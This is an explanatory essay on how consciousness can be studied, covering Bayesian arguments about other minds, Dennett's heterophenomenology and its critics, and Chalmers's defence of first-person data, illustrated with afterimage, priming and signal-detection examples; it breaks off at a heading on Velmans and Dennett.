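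1. Before she tries, she works out the chance that a given person has F. If everyone has it, the chance is 1. If the share could be anything, the average share is 1/2. So the chance is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4.
2. She stares at the red square and sees green. This was certain if everyone has F and had a chance of only 1/2 otherwise. Her credence that everyone has F therefore rises from 1/2 to ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3, and the rival hypothesis falls to 1/3.
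3. Her view of the shares changes too. If the share could be anything, she was more likely to find F in herself if the share was large than if it was small. Weighting each share x in proportion to x raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3.
4. The chance that the next person has F is now ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ⅔ = 8/9.

One case has cut the chance that the next person lacks F from 1/4 to 1/9. If a second person also has F, the chance falls to 1/16, and after n people who all have F it is 1/(n + 2)². The first case makes the largest difference. If Ruth had seen no green, she would have had to give up the hypothesis that everyone has F, and the chance that the next person has F would have dropped from 3/4 to 1/3.

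The result depends on Ruth's starting credence. Giving a credence of one half to the hypothesis that everyone has the experience is reasonable for an effect that probably comes from the way eyes work. It would have been rash for mental imagery, which Titchener found vivid in himself and Watson could not find in himself at all. The calculation also assumes that Ruth was picked at random, but the subjects of published cases often aren't. Dalton wrote his paper because his colour vision was unusual, and nobody would have published a report of normal colour vision.

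Now let F be being conscious at all, and suppose that Ruth could not have been an observer without it. She looks into her own mind and finds F, but she was bound to find it whether everyone has F or only one person in a thousand does. The result had a chance of 1 on every hypothesis, so it favours none of them. Her credences therefore stay at 1/2 and 1/2 in step 2, the average share stays at 1/2 in step 3, and the chance that the next person is conscious stays at 3/4.

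A pollster might ring doorbells to find out how many people are at home on weekday mornings. If she keeps trying doors until somebody answers, she learns nothing from finding that person at home, but she does learn something if she picks one door at random and somebody opens it. The figure of 3/4 rests on treating Ruth like the person who eventually came to the door. Philosophers disagree about this, and some would count Ruth's existence as an observer as evidence in its own right, much as if somebody had opened the one door picked at random. On that view the figure goes back up to 8/9.

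Wittgenstein's own example was pain, which differs from consciousness here. Some people are born unable to feel pain but can still observe the world. Ruth could have been one of them, so her finding that burns hurt her is some evidence that they hurt others.

To conclude that other people are conscious, Ruth needs an argument that does not depend on counting cases. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people infer other minds much as scientists infer things they cannot observe, because the hypothesis that others have experiences explains their behavior better than rival hypotheses do. One objection is that a physiologist could explain why Ruth's friend snatched his hand away by tracing the nerves and muscles, without mentioning pain. But Ruth knows that in her own body the same kind of nerve and muscle activity comes with pain. Anyone who thinks it does not in her friend's body, although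 the two bodies work in the same way, has to explain what is special about Ruth.

This argument gives Ruth a reason to put more than half her credence on "everyone" before she considers her own case, so it does not matter that she was bound to find herself conscious. If she puts credence c on "everyone" and the rest on the hypothesis that the share of people who are conscious could be anything, the chance that the next person is conscious is (1 + c)/2, which is 99 per cent when c = 0.98.

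How high c should be depends on how alike the bodies are. In Scientific American's *Jellyfish, Sexbots and the Solipsism Problem*, the science journalist John Horgan is fairly confident that other people are conscious because they are so similar to him, and less confident about creatures that are less like him. Ruth's friend has the same kind of eyes, nerves and brain as she does. For a jellyfish, which has no central nervous system, she would have to start with a much lower c.

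## How does Dennett turn private experience into public data?

Ruth cannot establish by counting cases whether her friend has any experiences. Daniel Dennett proposed a way for psychologists to study what the friend experiences without settling that question first. The psychologist collects what people say about their experience, works out what they believe about it, and only later asks whether those beliefs are true.

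In *How to Study Consciousness Empirically*, Dennett (1982) called this heterophenomenology, meaning a catalogue of how things seem to someone other than oneself. He developed it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and defended it in "Who's On First?" (2003). In his view, psychophysicists, cognitive psychologists and clinicians were practising the method before he named it.

Dennett arranges the ways of studying minds on a scale. Researchers can experiment on anaesthetized or awake animals. They can also treat people like laboratory rats, training them with small rewards and explaining as little as possible, which is roughly how Watson proposed to find out whether a man could tell two reds apart. Or they can let subjects collaborate, make suggestions and say what the experience is like. Dennett thinks only this last approach has much hope of taking subjectivity seriously. He still counts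 it as third-person science, because the experimenter works from what somebody else says and does.

### The method, step by step

Suppose a psychologist wants to study Ruth's green afterimage in Dennett's way.

1. She records the sounds Ruth makes and the moments at which Ruth presses a key.
2. She interprets the sounds as speech acts, which are things people do with words, such as reporting, asking or correcting. If she has told Ruth to press the key when the square fades, the key press is a speech act too, with a definite meaning and an exact time.
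3. From the speech acts she compiles a list of what Ruth believes about her experience: that she sees a bluish-green square, that it drifts when her eyes move, that it has now gone. Dennett calls this Ruth's heterophenomenological world, the world as it seems to her.
4. She adds whatever she can measure of Ruth's brain, behaviour and surroundings at the same time.
5. She takes no position on whether Ruth's beliefs are true.

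The psychologist now has all the data that a theory of Ruth's consciousness must explain. Dennett admits that the fifth step leads to odd behavior. If you ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down "subject S believes the building is on fire" and ask what it was like to believe that.

In return, Ruth gets what Dennett calls dictatorial authority over how things seem to her, but not over what is going on inside her. Even if she says that the green has a quality she cannot put into words, the psychologist adds to the list that she believes this. If the belief is true, a theory has to explain what the quality is and why Ruth can't describe it, and if it is false, a theory has to explain why she believes it anyway.

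Dennett compares the interpreter to a novel reader, who can say what is true of Sherlock Holmes in the stories without asking whether Holmes existed. In 1991 he also imagined anthropologists studying a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. They can write down everything the tribe says about the god without believing in him or calling the tribe liars. If they found a man in the forest who had done many of the deeds credited to Feenoman, they would have to decide whether he was enough like the god to be the one the tribe had been talking about.

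Dennett proposes to treat experiences the same way, as the philosopher Dan Zahavi explains in *Killing the straw man* (2007). Once the list is complete, researchers look in the brain for something that fits it. If they find a good fit, they have discovered what Ruth was really talking about. If they find nothing like it, she was mistaken.

Dennett uses "belief" in an undemanding sense. He thinks that calling something a believer means adopting the intentional stance, which is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that Ruth believes the square is green describes her overall state, much as "200 horsepower" describes an engine. It does not imply that her brain contains a sentence stating that belief.

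### Why stop at beliefs?

Dennett's reason depends on his four levels, which split a report into the verbal judgment and the bare utterance that carries it:

Dennett distinguishes the conscious experience itself, the belief about the experience, the verbal judgment expressing that belief, and the utterance, which may be a sound or a key press.

The raw data are utterances, which the psychologist interprets as verbal judgments expressing the subject's beliefs about her experiences. Dennett argues that the psychologist should stop at those beliefs and not go on to the experiences themselves, even when the two differ. Suppose Ruth has a faint second afterimage but doesn't believe she has it. The afterimage is then as inaccessible to her as to the psychologist, so including it would give nobody any more data. If Ruth instead believes her afterimage is a vivid green when it is really a pale one,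 the psychologist needs to explain her belief, because there is no vivid green to explain.

The first half of the argument needs a small qualification, because an afterimage that Ruth has overlooked might still affect her behaviour, for example by making her slower to spot a green dot in the same part of the wall. Dennett's data would include this effect, since they cover behaviour as well as beliefs.

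The philosopher Joseph Levine objected in 1994 that experiences themselves, and not just people's verbal judgments about them, are the primary data a theory must account for. Dennett replied by asking how anyone could catalogue experiences, before having a theory, except through people's beliefs about them. This is a good answer about how to collect data, but Levine was also making a claim about what needs explaining, which can differ from the data collected. Astronomers studying an exploding star, for example, may have only brightness readings, but they want to explain the explosion rather than the readings.

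Dennett's argument also deals only with cases in which belief and experience disagree. Usually, when Ruth believes that she sees green, she is right. Levine wants to know why green looks the way it does to her, and a theory could explain every word she says without explaining that. Dennett can reply that whatever Levine thinks the theory leaves out, such as the peculiar look of green, is already on the list, because Ruth believes that green has a peculiar look. They then disagree about whether explaining that belief also explains the look, which a rule for collecting data can't settle.

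Piccinini sees a problem in a lower step, the move from (d) to (b). In his post *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, he points out that Dennett gives no instructions for spotting subjects who lie or joke. When Piccinini's daughter says she is not hungry, he rarely concludes that she believes it. He sometimes concludes that she isn't hungry, and sometimes that she dislikes the food on her plate. He would let researchers infer whatever mental state all the evidence supports, even if it isn't a belief. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who translated one of Dennett's books into Polish, replied in a comment on the post that interpreting people already involves telling sincere speech from insincere, and that psychologists are good at it.

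Piccinini also rejects Dennett's claim that the move comes before all theory, because "belief" is itself a theoretical term in a science of the mind. When he raised this point as a referee for Dennett's paper, Dennett's only change was a footnote saying that interpretation presupposes only that the speaker is capable of meaningful communication. That is fair if "belief" means no more than what a person sincerely says, but not if a belief is a particular state in the head, since people can sincerely say things that correspond to no such state.

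### What would count as a foul?

Anthony Jack complained to Dennett that his definition of heterophenomenology was so broad that it covered everything, and asked what it would rule out. Dennett gave one example, "lone-wolf autophenomenology," his term for research in which the experimenter and the subject are the same person.

Dennett has no objection to scientists trying their experiments on themselves. They have always done so, to test a hunch about what a stimulus feels like or to spot problems with the set-up that might spoil the results. But he thinks that it isn't science until they run a controlled experiment on naive subjects, people who don't know what the researcher hopes to find. If introspection convinces a researcher that experience has some unsuspected feature, her conviction is a datum that she or someone else ought to explain, but other scientists should not assume that it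 is true.

John Dalton's paper on his own colour vision is a good test of this rule because he was both subject and experimenter. The scientists who examined his preserved eyes treated the paper as Dennett would, accepting his descriptions as an account of how colours seemed to him and setting aside his explanation. So a paper by someone who studies only himself can supply excellent data once another researcher uses it.

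Dennett doubts that anyone thinks a researcher's own introspection could stand alone as published evidence for a substantive claim about consciousness. He is probably right, but the need for naive subjects is less clear, since vision scientists often serve as their own observers. This works because the observers can check one another and because many of the tasks have right answers. Researchers who study themselves still risk letting their expectations shape what they notice, as Titchener's students may have learned to see the colours in the instructor's volume. Using naive subjects is one remedy for that, but not the only one.

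Some researchers want the experimenter to be closer to the subject. Francisco Varela and Jonathan Shear described an ideal interviewer who knows the experience firsthand and empathizes with the subject, and Evan Thompson added that such empathy requires bodies of a similar type. Dennett asks whether this would bar slender investigators from studying obese people, or men from studying women's consciousness. He says the way to test such a restriction would be to let both kinds of investigator try and see whether one kind did worse.

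Dennett is also wary of too much trust between experimenter and subject. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until a psychologist found that he was responding to small movements the questioner made unknowingly. If an experimenter and subject are eager to agree, they can mislead each other in a similar way.

### Two experiments

Dennett uses two lines of research to show how his neutrality works in practice. In the first, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of line drawings of solid objects. The subjects pressed one button if the drawings showed the same object from different angles and another if they showed different objects. Most subjects said they solved the problem by rotating one object in their imagination to see whether it matched the other.

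Shepard and Metzler measured how long the answers took. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two views, at a rate of about 60 degrees a second in practised subjects. In symbols,

T = a + θ / 60,

where T is the time in seconds, θ is the angle in degrees and a is the time needed when no turning is required. A pair 120 degrees apart therefore takes a second longer than a pair 60 degrees apart. It also made no difference whether the turn was in the plane of the page or in depth, although a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. That is what one would expect if people were turning a solid object in imagination and not matching flat patterns.

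The dispute continued for decades after this result. Zenon Pylyshyn and others proposed alternative explanations, for example that people know how long a real object takes to turn and, without meaning to, time their answers to match. Dennett points out that the subjects had said all along that they were rotating images. If psychologists simply believed their subjects, Shepard would not have needed to time anyone.

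In 2007 Dennett added that whether the subjects spoke the truth depends on how well their words fit what researchers eventually find. He compared them to a shaman who says that demons inhabit his patient, when the illness turns out to be caused by bacilli. Whether to say the shaman was right or wrong about the demons is a matter of judgment.

The second case is masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen very briefly and follows it at once with a mask, such as a blank rectangle, and then asks the subject to complete a word that begins with "fri". People who were shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid", and people who were shown "scared" are more likely to write "fright". Both groups say in all sincerity that they saw no word before the rectangle. Dennett sets out two accounts of what happened:

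A. The subjects were conscious of the word, but the mask made them forget it immediately, and it still influenced their answers.

B. The subjects picked up information from the word unconsciously, and the mask kept it from ever reaching consciousness.

A subject can't help to choose between these accounts because, as far as she can tell, her experience would be the same on either. The psychologist should record that there seemed to the subject to be no word, and leave the choice to later theory. Suppose researchers found that the primed subjects had responded to a feature that, in all other circumstances, people can detect only when they are conscious of it. That would favour A, and the subjects would learn from the researchers that they had been conscious of the word.

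Such a theory would need a starting point, since somebody has to say which of the other cases are conscious. Dennett says researchers would begin from everyday assumptions about what people are conscious of and would reject any theory that strayed too far from them, such as one on which nobody is ever conscious of sounds. But these assumptions come from what people say and believe about their own experience. So although he won't presume that any particular report is true, he gives some credit to reports in general when he builds the theory. This brings him fairly close to Max Velmans's critical phenomenology, which accepts reports unless there is a specific reason for doubt.

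Dennett was also less open-minded about A and B in 1991 than in 2003. In *Consciousness Explained* he discussed a similar effect, in which people fail to report a disc because a ring follows it very quickly. He argued that at such short intervals nothing could decide between the two accounts, and that there was no fact about which was right. Chalmers therefore had some reason to say that Dennett saw no basis for choosing between them.

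Goldman objects that consciousness researchers are not neutral. He says they rely substantially on subjects' beliefs about their experience, or the lack of it, so Dennett has misdescribed the standard practice. Dennett replies that neutrality is so thoroughly built into psychology that Goldman failed to notice it. He cites mental rotation and signal detection theory, which psychophysicists use to separate how well a person can detect something from how ready she is to say so.

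Suppose Ruth and her friend watch for a faint light. Ruth says "yes" on 84 per cent of the trials with a light and on 50 per cent of the trials without one. Her friend says "yes" on 50 per cent and 16 per cent. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of "yes" answers when the light is on, F is the share when it is off, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For Ruth, d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1, and for her friend it is about 0 − (−1) = 1. Ruth reports many more lights, but she detects them no better than he does. A psychologist who took the reports at face value would conclude that her eyes were sharper.

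This shows that psychologists are cautious, which Goldman need not deny. In the rotation debate, nobody doubted that it seemed to the subjects that they were turning an object; the dispute was about what process lay behind this. Dennett says that accepting how things seemed to the subjects is following his method, while Goldman would say that it is believing them about their experience. In this example, it is hard to see what the two disagree about.

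Goldman and Dennett do differ over masked priming. Many psychologists describe it as unconscious perception, which requires believing subjects who say they saw nothing. Others have refused for decades to accept a denial alone, and want proof that subjects do no better than chance when guessing whether a word was there. So Goldman is right about much of actual practice, and Dennett about the more careful part of it. Rigato and Rennie (2021) suggest that researchers stop debating whether to accept what subjects know about their own experience and ask how best to do so. The two groups of psychologists seem to have been arguing about the second question already.

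### Dennett and the phenomenologists

Dennett recommends his method partly by contrasting it with classical phenomenology, the tradition that Edmund Husserl founded in Germany around 1900. In *Consciousness Explained* he described Husserl's method as a special technique of introspection, in which the philosopher "brackets" the outside world to inspect the pure contents of his own mind. He grouped phenomenology with the introspection of Wundt and Titchener and said neither had produced a method everyone could agree on.

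Zahavi thinks this is a mistake about the phenomenologists. In *Logical Investigations*, the book he regarded as his breakthrough, Husserl argues against reducing logic to psychology, develops a theory of parts and wholes, and analyzes how pictures represent things. Later phenomenologists disputed much of it, but Zahavi knows of none who did so by claiming to have introspected better. When Husserl bracketed the world, he stopped taking its existence for granted so that he could study how it appears. On this view, one describes the difference between tasting wine and tasting water by attending to the wine and the water.

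Zahavi also rejects the charge that phenomenologists study only themselves. Maurice Merleau-Ponty denied that consciousness is visible to only one person, and Max Scheler thought that we see another person's joy in his laughter rather than infer it. Husserl held that an object counts as objective only in relation to a community of subjects. Drummond (2007), in *Phenomenology*, agrees with Zahavi that Dennett mistook the phenomenologists for introspective psychologists.

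Zahavi's evidence from Husserl's books is strong, and it weakens the contrast Dennett drew, but it does little harm to Dennett's method. Zahavi says that others can correct phenomenologists' analyses, and Dennett would gladly accept any such analysis as a hypothesis to test on naive subjects. In 2007 Dennett answered that he could see no difference between his own approach and the one Zahavi favoured.

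He said the same of neurophenomenology, the programme Varela started, in which researchers compare trained subjects' descriptions of their experience with recordings from their brains. The researchers are studying other people, so by Dennett's rule they are doing third-person science. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* similarly argues that the programme's experiments are standard cognitive science, since they treat verbal reports as data. These replies are reasonable, but if studying someone else is enough to make research heterophenomenology, Jack was right that the term excludes very little.

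### Does the interpreter need experiences of her own?

Someone has to interpret Ruth's words, and perhaps only a person with experiences can do that. The Husserl scholar Eduard Marbach criticised Dennett along these lines in 1994, and Zahavi takes up the criticism. If the psychologist may use only what she can observe from outside, she cannot draw on her own experience of pain or colour. It is then hard to see how she could understand what Ruth is saying, or why it would occur to her that Ruth had experiences.

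Dalton's case shows that interpreters can do without some of the relevant experience. He never saw pink as his friends did, but he recorded correctly that the geranium looked the same to them by candlelight as by day. Similarly, someone who has never had an afterimage can write down that Ruth sees a drifting green square. An interpreter who has never had any experience at all is a much more extreme case. Such an interpreter might predict perfectly what Ruth would say next, and Dennett thinks that successful prediction is all there is to understanding her. Marbach and Zahavi think that something would be missing. Dennett could also allow the psychologist to use her own experience to guess what Ruth means, just as he allows scientists to try out their own apparatus, provided that the psychologist checks the guesses against what Ruth goes on to say and do. This seems to meet the practical side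 of the objection.

Replying to Dennett's 2007 defence, Vallor (2009) argues more radically in *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science* that his method is incoherent, because a science of consciousness could have authority only by virtue of first-person evidence, which the method treats as fiction. For example, a psychologist who records that Ruth pressed the key knows this because she saw it, and seeing is an experience. The worry is why she should trust her own experience and not Ruth's.

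Dennett can reply that the psychologist is trusting her eyes about the key, and that this doesn't commit her to any view about her own experience of seeing it. A colleague can look at the key too, or read the computer's log. Ruth deserves the same trust when she reports what is on the wall. But her report of the green square is about how things seem to her, and the psychologist would be just as neutral about a similar report from her colleague. This reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it would not satisfy Husserl, who thought that philosophers must also explain how the colleague's observation comes to count as evidence.

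### Is the method neutral?

Dennett held a controversial theory of consciousness called illusionism. It says that experience as people usually conceive of it, with private felt qualities such as the hurtfulness of pain, does not exist, although people are disposed to believe it does. Several critics suspect that he built this conclusion into his method. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, points out that for Dennett qualities such as redness and itchiness do not really exist, and asks how researchers should then treat subjects' reports of them.

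Zahavi traces a shift away from neutrality in Dennett's writings. A philosopher's zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Dennett first says that his method is neutral about whether a subject is a zombie, since zombies would produce the same reports. Elsewhere in the 1991 book he says that we are all zombies, meaning that consciousness lacks the special qualities people credit it with, not that nobody is conscious. Zahavi observes that someone who denies that those qualities exist is no longer neutral about them.

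Zahavi adds that reports can be wrong without giving us a reason to doubt experiences in general. Mammograms are sometimes wrong, but no doctor concludes that we should be neutral about whether breast cancer exists. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts all experience because some reports are false. However, doctors can be confident because they also have biopsies, while psychologists have no equally direct way to check an experience.

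In 2007 Dennett answered that his method does not assume that subjects are deluded, and he was right. A psychologist can go through all five steps with Ruth and then conclude that everything she said was true. He also presented part of his own theory as a research finding. Surgeons could have discovered a control room in the brain where a little inner agent watched a display, but they didn't. This is evidence against an inner theatre, but it doesn't bear on whether pain has a felt quality, since a surgeon would find the same nerves and brain tissue either way.

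The method is less neutral about what a theory has to explain. Suppose one theorist says Ruth's afterimage has a felt quality, which causes her beliefs about it, and another, an illusionist, says a process in her visual system produces the same beliefs without any such quality. Both theories can explain every item on the psychologist's list, and the illusionist's assumes less. His theory therefore has the advantage if the list is all that needs explaining, but it fails if the felt quality needs explaining too. Galen Strawson would say it fails, because if it seems to Ruth that she feels pain, that seeming is itself an experience. Dennett thinks that for something to seem painful to Ruth is just for her to judge that it is.

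Dennett complains that opponents who count felt qualities as data use "philosophical footwork" to win what they ought to win by experiment. He has a point, because they rule out his theory before anyone has tested it. But leaving those qualities out gives him an advantage too. The case for his list is that both sides accept everything on it. The illusionist and his opponent agree, for example, that Ruth said "green" and that she believes she saw it.

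## How does Chalmers defend first-person data as data?

David Chalmers thinks Dennett's list of what Ruth believes, which everybody can accept, leaves out the main thing. He thinks a science of consciousness has to explain the green square as Ruth experiences it, and that her words matter mostly because researchers can learn about that experience from them. In *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1999) takes it for granted that first-person data exist. Each of us can tell that we have experiences and that they differ from one time to another.

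Chalmers's main example in the 2004 paper is music. A psychologist can measure the sound that reaches a listener, its effects on her ear and auditory cortex, how she moves, and what she says afterwards. He agrees that all of this needs explaining. But anyone who has listened to music knows there is also something it is like to hear it, and he thinks a science of music that did not explain this would be seriously incomplete.

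Dennett objects to this sort of appeal, complaining that his opponents play "a little gorgeous Bach" and then ask whether anybody can seriously believe that third-person methods will capture it all. He is right that playing Bach proves nothing by itself, but Chalmers also has an argument.

### Structure and dynamics

To explain third-person data about the mind, Chalmers says, scientists have to explain what a system does, and they do that by finding a mechanism. Biologists explained how parents pass on traits by finding out how DNA copies itself. In the same way, neuroscientists can hope to explain how a brain tells red light from green. The argument turns on the structure of a system (how its parts are arranged) and its dynamics (how they change over time):

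1. Third-person data are about the structure and dynamics of physical systems.
2. Low-level structure and dynamics explain only higher-level structure and dynamics.
3. Explaining structure and dynamics is not enough to explain first-person data.
4. So nobody can wholly explain first-person data in terms of third-person data.

Some reductionists reject line 1, hoping that future neuroscience will go beyond structure and dynamics in ways nobody can yet imagine. That may happen, but such a science is hard to assess until someone can describe it.

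A better reply challenges line 2 by pointing out that explanations sometimes end in an identity. Once physicists found that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, it made no sense to ask why temperature accompanies their motion. If Ruth's seeing green just is a process in her visual system, explaining the process explains her seeing green. Chalmers has answered elsewhere that physicists could establish the identity because they already knew what temperature does, such as making mercury expand, and found that moving molecules do it. He thinks experience is different because there is more to it than what it does. That claim is line 3, so his defence of line 2 works only if line 3 is true.

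Line 3 looks too strong when applied to Ruth's afterimage. On the usual account, staring at red makes the cells in her eye that respond most to red light less sensitive, so when she looks at the white wall, the balance of signals tips towards green and she sees green, not red. The square drifts because the affected patch is on her retina and moves with her eyes, and it fades because the cells recover. These are features of her experience, not just of what she says. Chalmers can accept this, since in 1999 he distinguished the structure of experience, such as the similarities between colours and the layout of the visual field, from other aspects, such as the sensation of red itself. Line 3 can then be limited to why Ruth has any experience at all, and why green looks to her the way it does.

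Harnad, in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, calls this the problem of feeling and function, and thinks that only a causal explanation of how and why we feel would solve it. A reductionist can answer that people have been wrong before about what an explanation leaves out. In 1900, someone might have insisted that even a complete account of how traits pass from parent to child would leave heredity itself unexplained. Chalmers would say that heredity is just the passing on of traits, whereas Ruth knows about the look of green from having seen it. Dennett would say she knows only that green seems to her to have a special look. The argument can't settle this, because anyone who sides with Dennett will reject line 3.

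Another way to resist line 3 is to deny that there are two kinds of fact. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), the mainstream view is that "first-person" and "third-person" mark a difference in how people speak or think, not in the facts. A hiker with a perfect map may not know where she is on it, but the map does not leave out any hills. Perhaps Ruth's knowledge of green is likewise a special way of thinking about facts that a neuroscientist could state in other words. Chalmers has replied to such comparisons that someone could have the whole map, with his own position marked, and still not know what an experience is like for somebody else. The comparison therefore fails as it stands, though a reductionist can still say that this person lacks a way of thinking about Ruth's brain, not a further fact about her.

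Whether first-person data are data does not depend on this argument. Thermometer readings were data both before and after people knew what heat was. In 1999 Chalmers allowed that experiences might be identical to brain processes, but said scientists would have to discover this and could not stipulate it at the start. A reductionist who rejects line 3 can therefore agree with him that Ruth's experience is among the things to explain. Chalmers attributes roughly this position to the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who expects neuroscience to provide the explanation.

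Someone can also accept line 4 and conclude that experience lies outside science. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) takes this position, arguing that science is third-personal by definition and that this makes it objective. According to the paper, science will still discover a great deal about the brain processes that go with experience. But researchers can identify those processes only if they know when somebody is having the experience.

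Nikos Logothetis's work on monkeys shows why researchers need reports of what a subject sees. When an animal's two eyes receive different pictures, it seems to see first one and then the other, although the pictures stay the same. Logothetis trained monkeys to report each change. Activity in the primary visual cortex, where input from the eyes first reaches the cortex, mostly followed the pictures, while activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, closely followed the reports. Without the reports, he could not have known which activity went with what the monkeys saw.

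Chalmers wants a science that sums up many such findings in increasingly general principles linking experience to the brain. Researchers would accept the simplest of these principles without further explanation, as physicists accept their basic laws. He adds that they can do this without deciding whether mind and brain are two things or one.

### Crusoe's brain scanner

A science of consciousness needs first-person data from many people, and Chalmers calls the privacy of those data a deep but not paralysing limitation. He points out first that everyone has direct access to their own data, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island with the latest brain-imaging equipment, could make considerable progress towards such a science.

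Popper also imagined a Crusoe, to show what a scientist without colleagues lacks. Chalmers's Crusoe has no colleagues either, but he can check his reports against a scanner, whereas Wittgenstein's diarist had only his own impression to go on. Suppose Crusoe stares at a red square a hundred times and each time sees green while the scanner shows the same pattern of activity. If one day he writes "blue" although the pattern has not changed, he has a reason to wonder whether he wrote the wrong word.

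Wittgenstein considered a similar case in section 270 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where the diarist finds that whenever he writes his sign for a sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. Wittgenstein grants that this is useful, because the man can now tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising, but adds that it no longer seems to matter whether he recognised the sensation correctly. Dennett could say the same about Crusoe, whose notebook records a link between his brain and his judgments whether or not the judgments are right.

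Crusoe can reply that the simplest explanation of such a regular link is that he is having the same experience each time and recognising it. This inference is reasonable, and scientists make similar ones about things they cannot observe. The story shows that a person can investigate his own experience even though it is private, but not how that experience could become evidence for anybody else. If a ship rescues Crusoe and he publishes his notebook, his readers will have only his word for what he saw.

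### Taking Ruth's word for it

Second, Chalmers argues that taking someone's word is normal in science. An astronomer who reads a colleague's observations accepts that the colleague saw what he reported, rather than treating the observations as marks on paper whose cause she has to explain. Likewise, if Ruth says she sees a green square, researchers have good reason to believe her unless something suggests that her report is unreliable. Chalmers says many observers can share first-person data in this way.

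Although the astronomer could in principle look for herself, in practice she often can't, because a supernova fades and a comet may not return for centuries. She relies on her colleague because he and others like him have usually been right when someone did check. Ruth has a similar record. She can describe a wall, match colours and say which of two lights is brighter, and researchers can mark her answers right or wrong. They assume that someone who is accurate about these things is also fairly accurate about her afterimages.

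The assumption is sensible for a large green square in the middle of her view, but weaker for subtler experiences. Titchener's students were presumably good at naming the colours of ribbons and flowers, yet observers elsewhere described the colours of afterimages differently. The comparison with colleagues therefore explains how Ruth can pass information to a scientist, but how much to trust that information depends on the kind of report.

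Words also convey some features of an experience better than others. When Ruth says "green", her friend thinks of how green looks to him. If green looked to her the way red looks to him, they would still use the same words and match the same patches on a colour chart. He learns reliably that her square is closer to blue than to red, but he has to assume that the colour looks the same to both of them. Chalmers admitted in 1999 that ordinary descriptions usually communicate little to someone who has not had the same experience.

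Researchers have to assume more when they study creatures that cannot talk. Logothetis assumed that monkeys are conscious, and that they consciously see whatever they can use to guide their voluntary actions. Chalmers finds this reasonable for monkeys, but thinks it would be very difficult to draw conclusions about consciousness from experiments on insects.

### Is physics in the same position?

All this assumes that other people are conscious and that what they say mostly reflects their experience. Chalmers concedes that researchers cannot test this assumption directly. In his third argument, he compares it with the physicist's assumption that there is an external world and that perception reflects its state, which physicists cannot test directly either. He says that both assumptions seem reasonable and that each makes a science possible.

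Each assumption has two parts, and the comparison works well for one of them. A physicist can't prove to a determined sceptic that there is a world outside her mind, and a psychologist can't prove that there are other minds, but neither needs such a proof before starting work.

The comparison is less convincing for the claim that perceptions, or reports, are mostly accurate, because physicists can check particular perceptions against one another, as Bessel did with astronomers' timings. Chalmers could answer that, even when physicists read a dial, they are comparing a perception with other perceptions, their own or other people's, and never directly with the world. Psychologists can likewise check reports against other reports, behaviour and brain activity.

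This is a good answer, but the checks are not equally strong. Suppose there is an even chance that a new star exists, and an astronomer whose reports are right nine times in ten reports seeing it. The odds that it exists are now 9 to 1. If a second, equally reliable astronomer reports it independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1, because two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if Ruth was wrong the first time she described her afterimage, whatever misled her will probably mislead her again. If her first report also gives odds of 9 to 1, and any error in it is certain to recur, repeating the report leaves the odds unchanged.

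Agreement between people isn't always an independent check in physics either. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, and asking more people would only confirm the mistake. A photograph, or a coin held at arm's length, reveals it because these don't go wrong in the same way as the eye. Psychologists can sometimes find a similar check for private experience, as Ramachandran and Hubbard did with synaesthetes.

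The comparison with physics partly holds. Psychologists, like physicists, can assume that their source of information is mostly reliable and then look for particular errors. But several physicists can observe the same star, while psychologists have to check Ruth's square through its effects on her or through similar experiences in other people. When an experience affects only what she says, psychologists have to rely on the assumption that her reports are accurate much more than physicists rely on any similar assumption.

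Hut and Shepard go further than Chalmers and suggest thinking of the brain as arising in experience, rather than experience in the brain, because all knowledge starts with experience. Even if they are right, the difference between first-person and third-person data remains, because when two astronomers have matching experiences of a star, the star explains why they match.

### Primitive methods and missing notation

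Chalmers concedes two further obstacles. One is that the methods for collecting first-person data are primitive. Most researchers rely on what he calls untutored introspection, asking people without special training what they experience. This works well enough for finding out whether someone sees a pink splotch, but much less well for the fine detail of a visual scene or for experience outside the focus of attention, because, as Comte warned, attending to an experience may change it. Emotions are harder still. In 1999 Chalmers wondered how far anyone could rely on an observer in a red-hot rage, and whether science could use the kind of investigation Proust carried out in his novels.

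Chalmers hopes that researchers can borrow techniques from Husserl's followers, the introspective psychologists and Eastern traditions of meditation without accepting their theories. He acknowledges that training can teach people to see what a theory predicts. But he points out that psychologists can now use third-person data as a check, and that they are aiming for a better description of experience, not a perfect one.

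The other obstacle is that scientists have no general notation for experiences. They need one to write down the data and also to state laws that connect experience with the brain. Chalmers lists four candidates, which can be tried out on Ruth's afterimage:

- Numbers for separate features, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of the green.
- A geometrical description of the whole experience, giving the shape of the square and its place in her visual field.
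- The information in the experience, which depends on how many alternatives there are. If Ruth could have seen any of 1,024 colours, all equally likely, then seeing this one amounts to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
- A description of what the experience represents, namely a green square on the wall.

None of these descriptions is obviously adequate. The numbers and the geometry depend on Ruth's ability to judge hue and position. The number of bits depends on how many colours she can distinguish, and psychologists have disagreed about such totals. Velmans cites Edwin Boring, who reported that Külpe's laboratory found fewer than 12,000 distinct sensations and Titchener's more than 44,000. The last description would fit a real green square as well as an afterimage, so it would have to add that Ruth doesn't take the square to be real.

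### Velmans and Dennett by email

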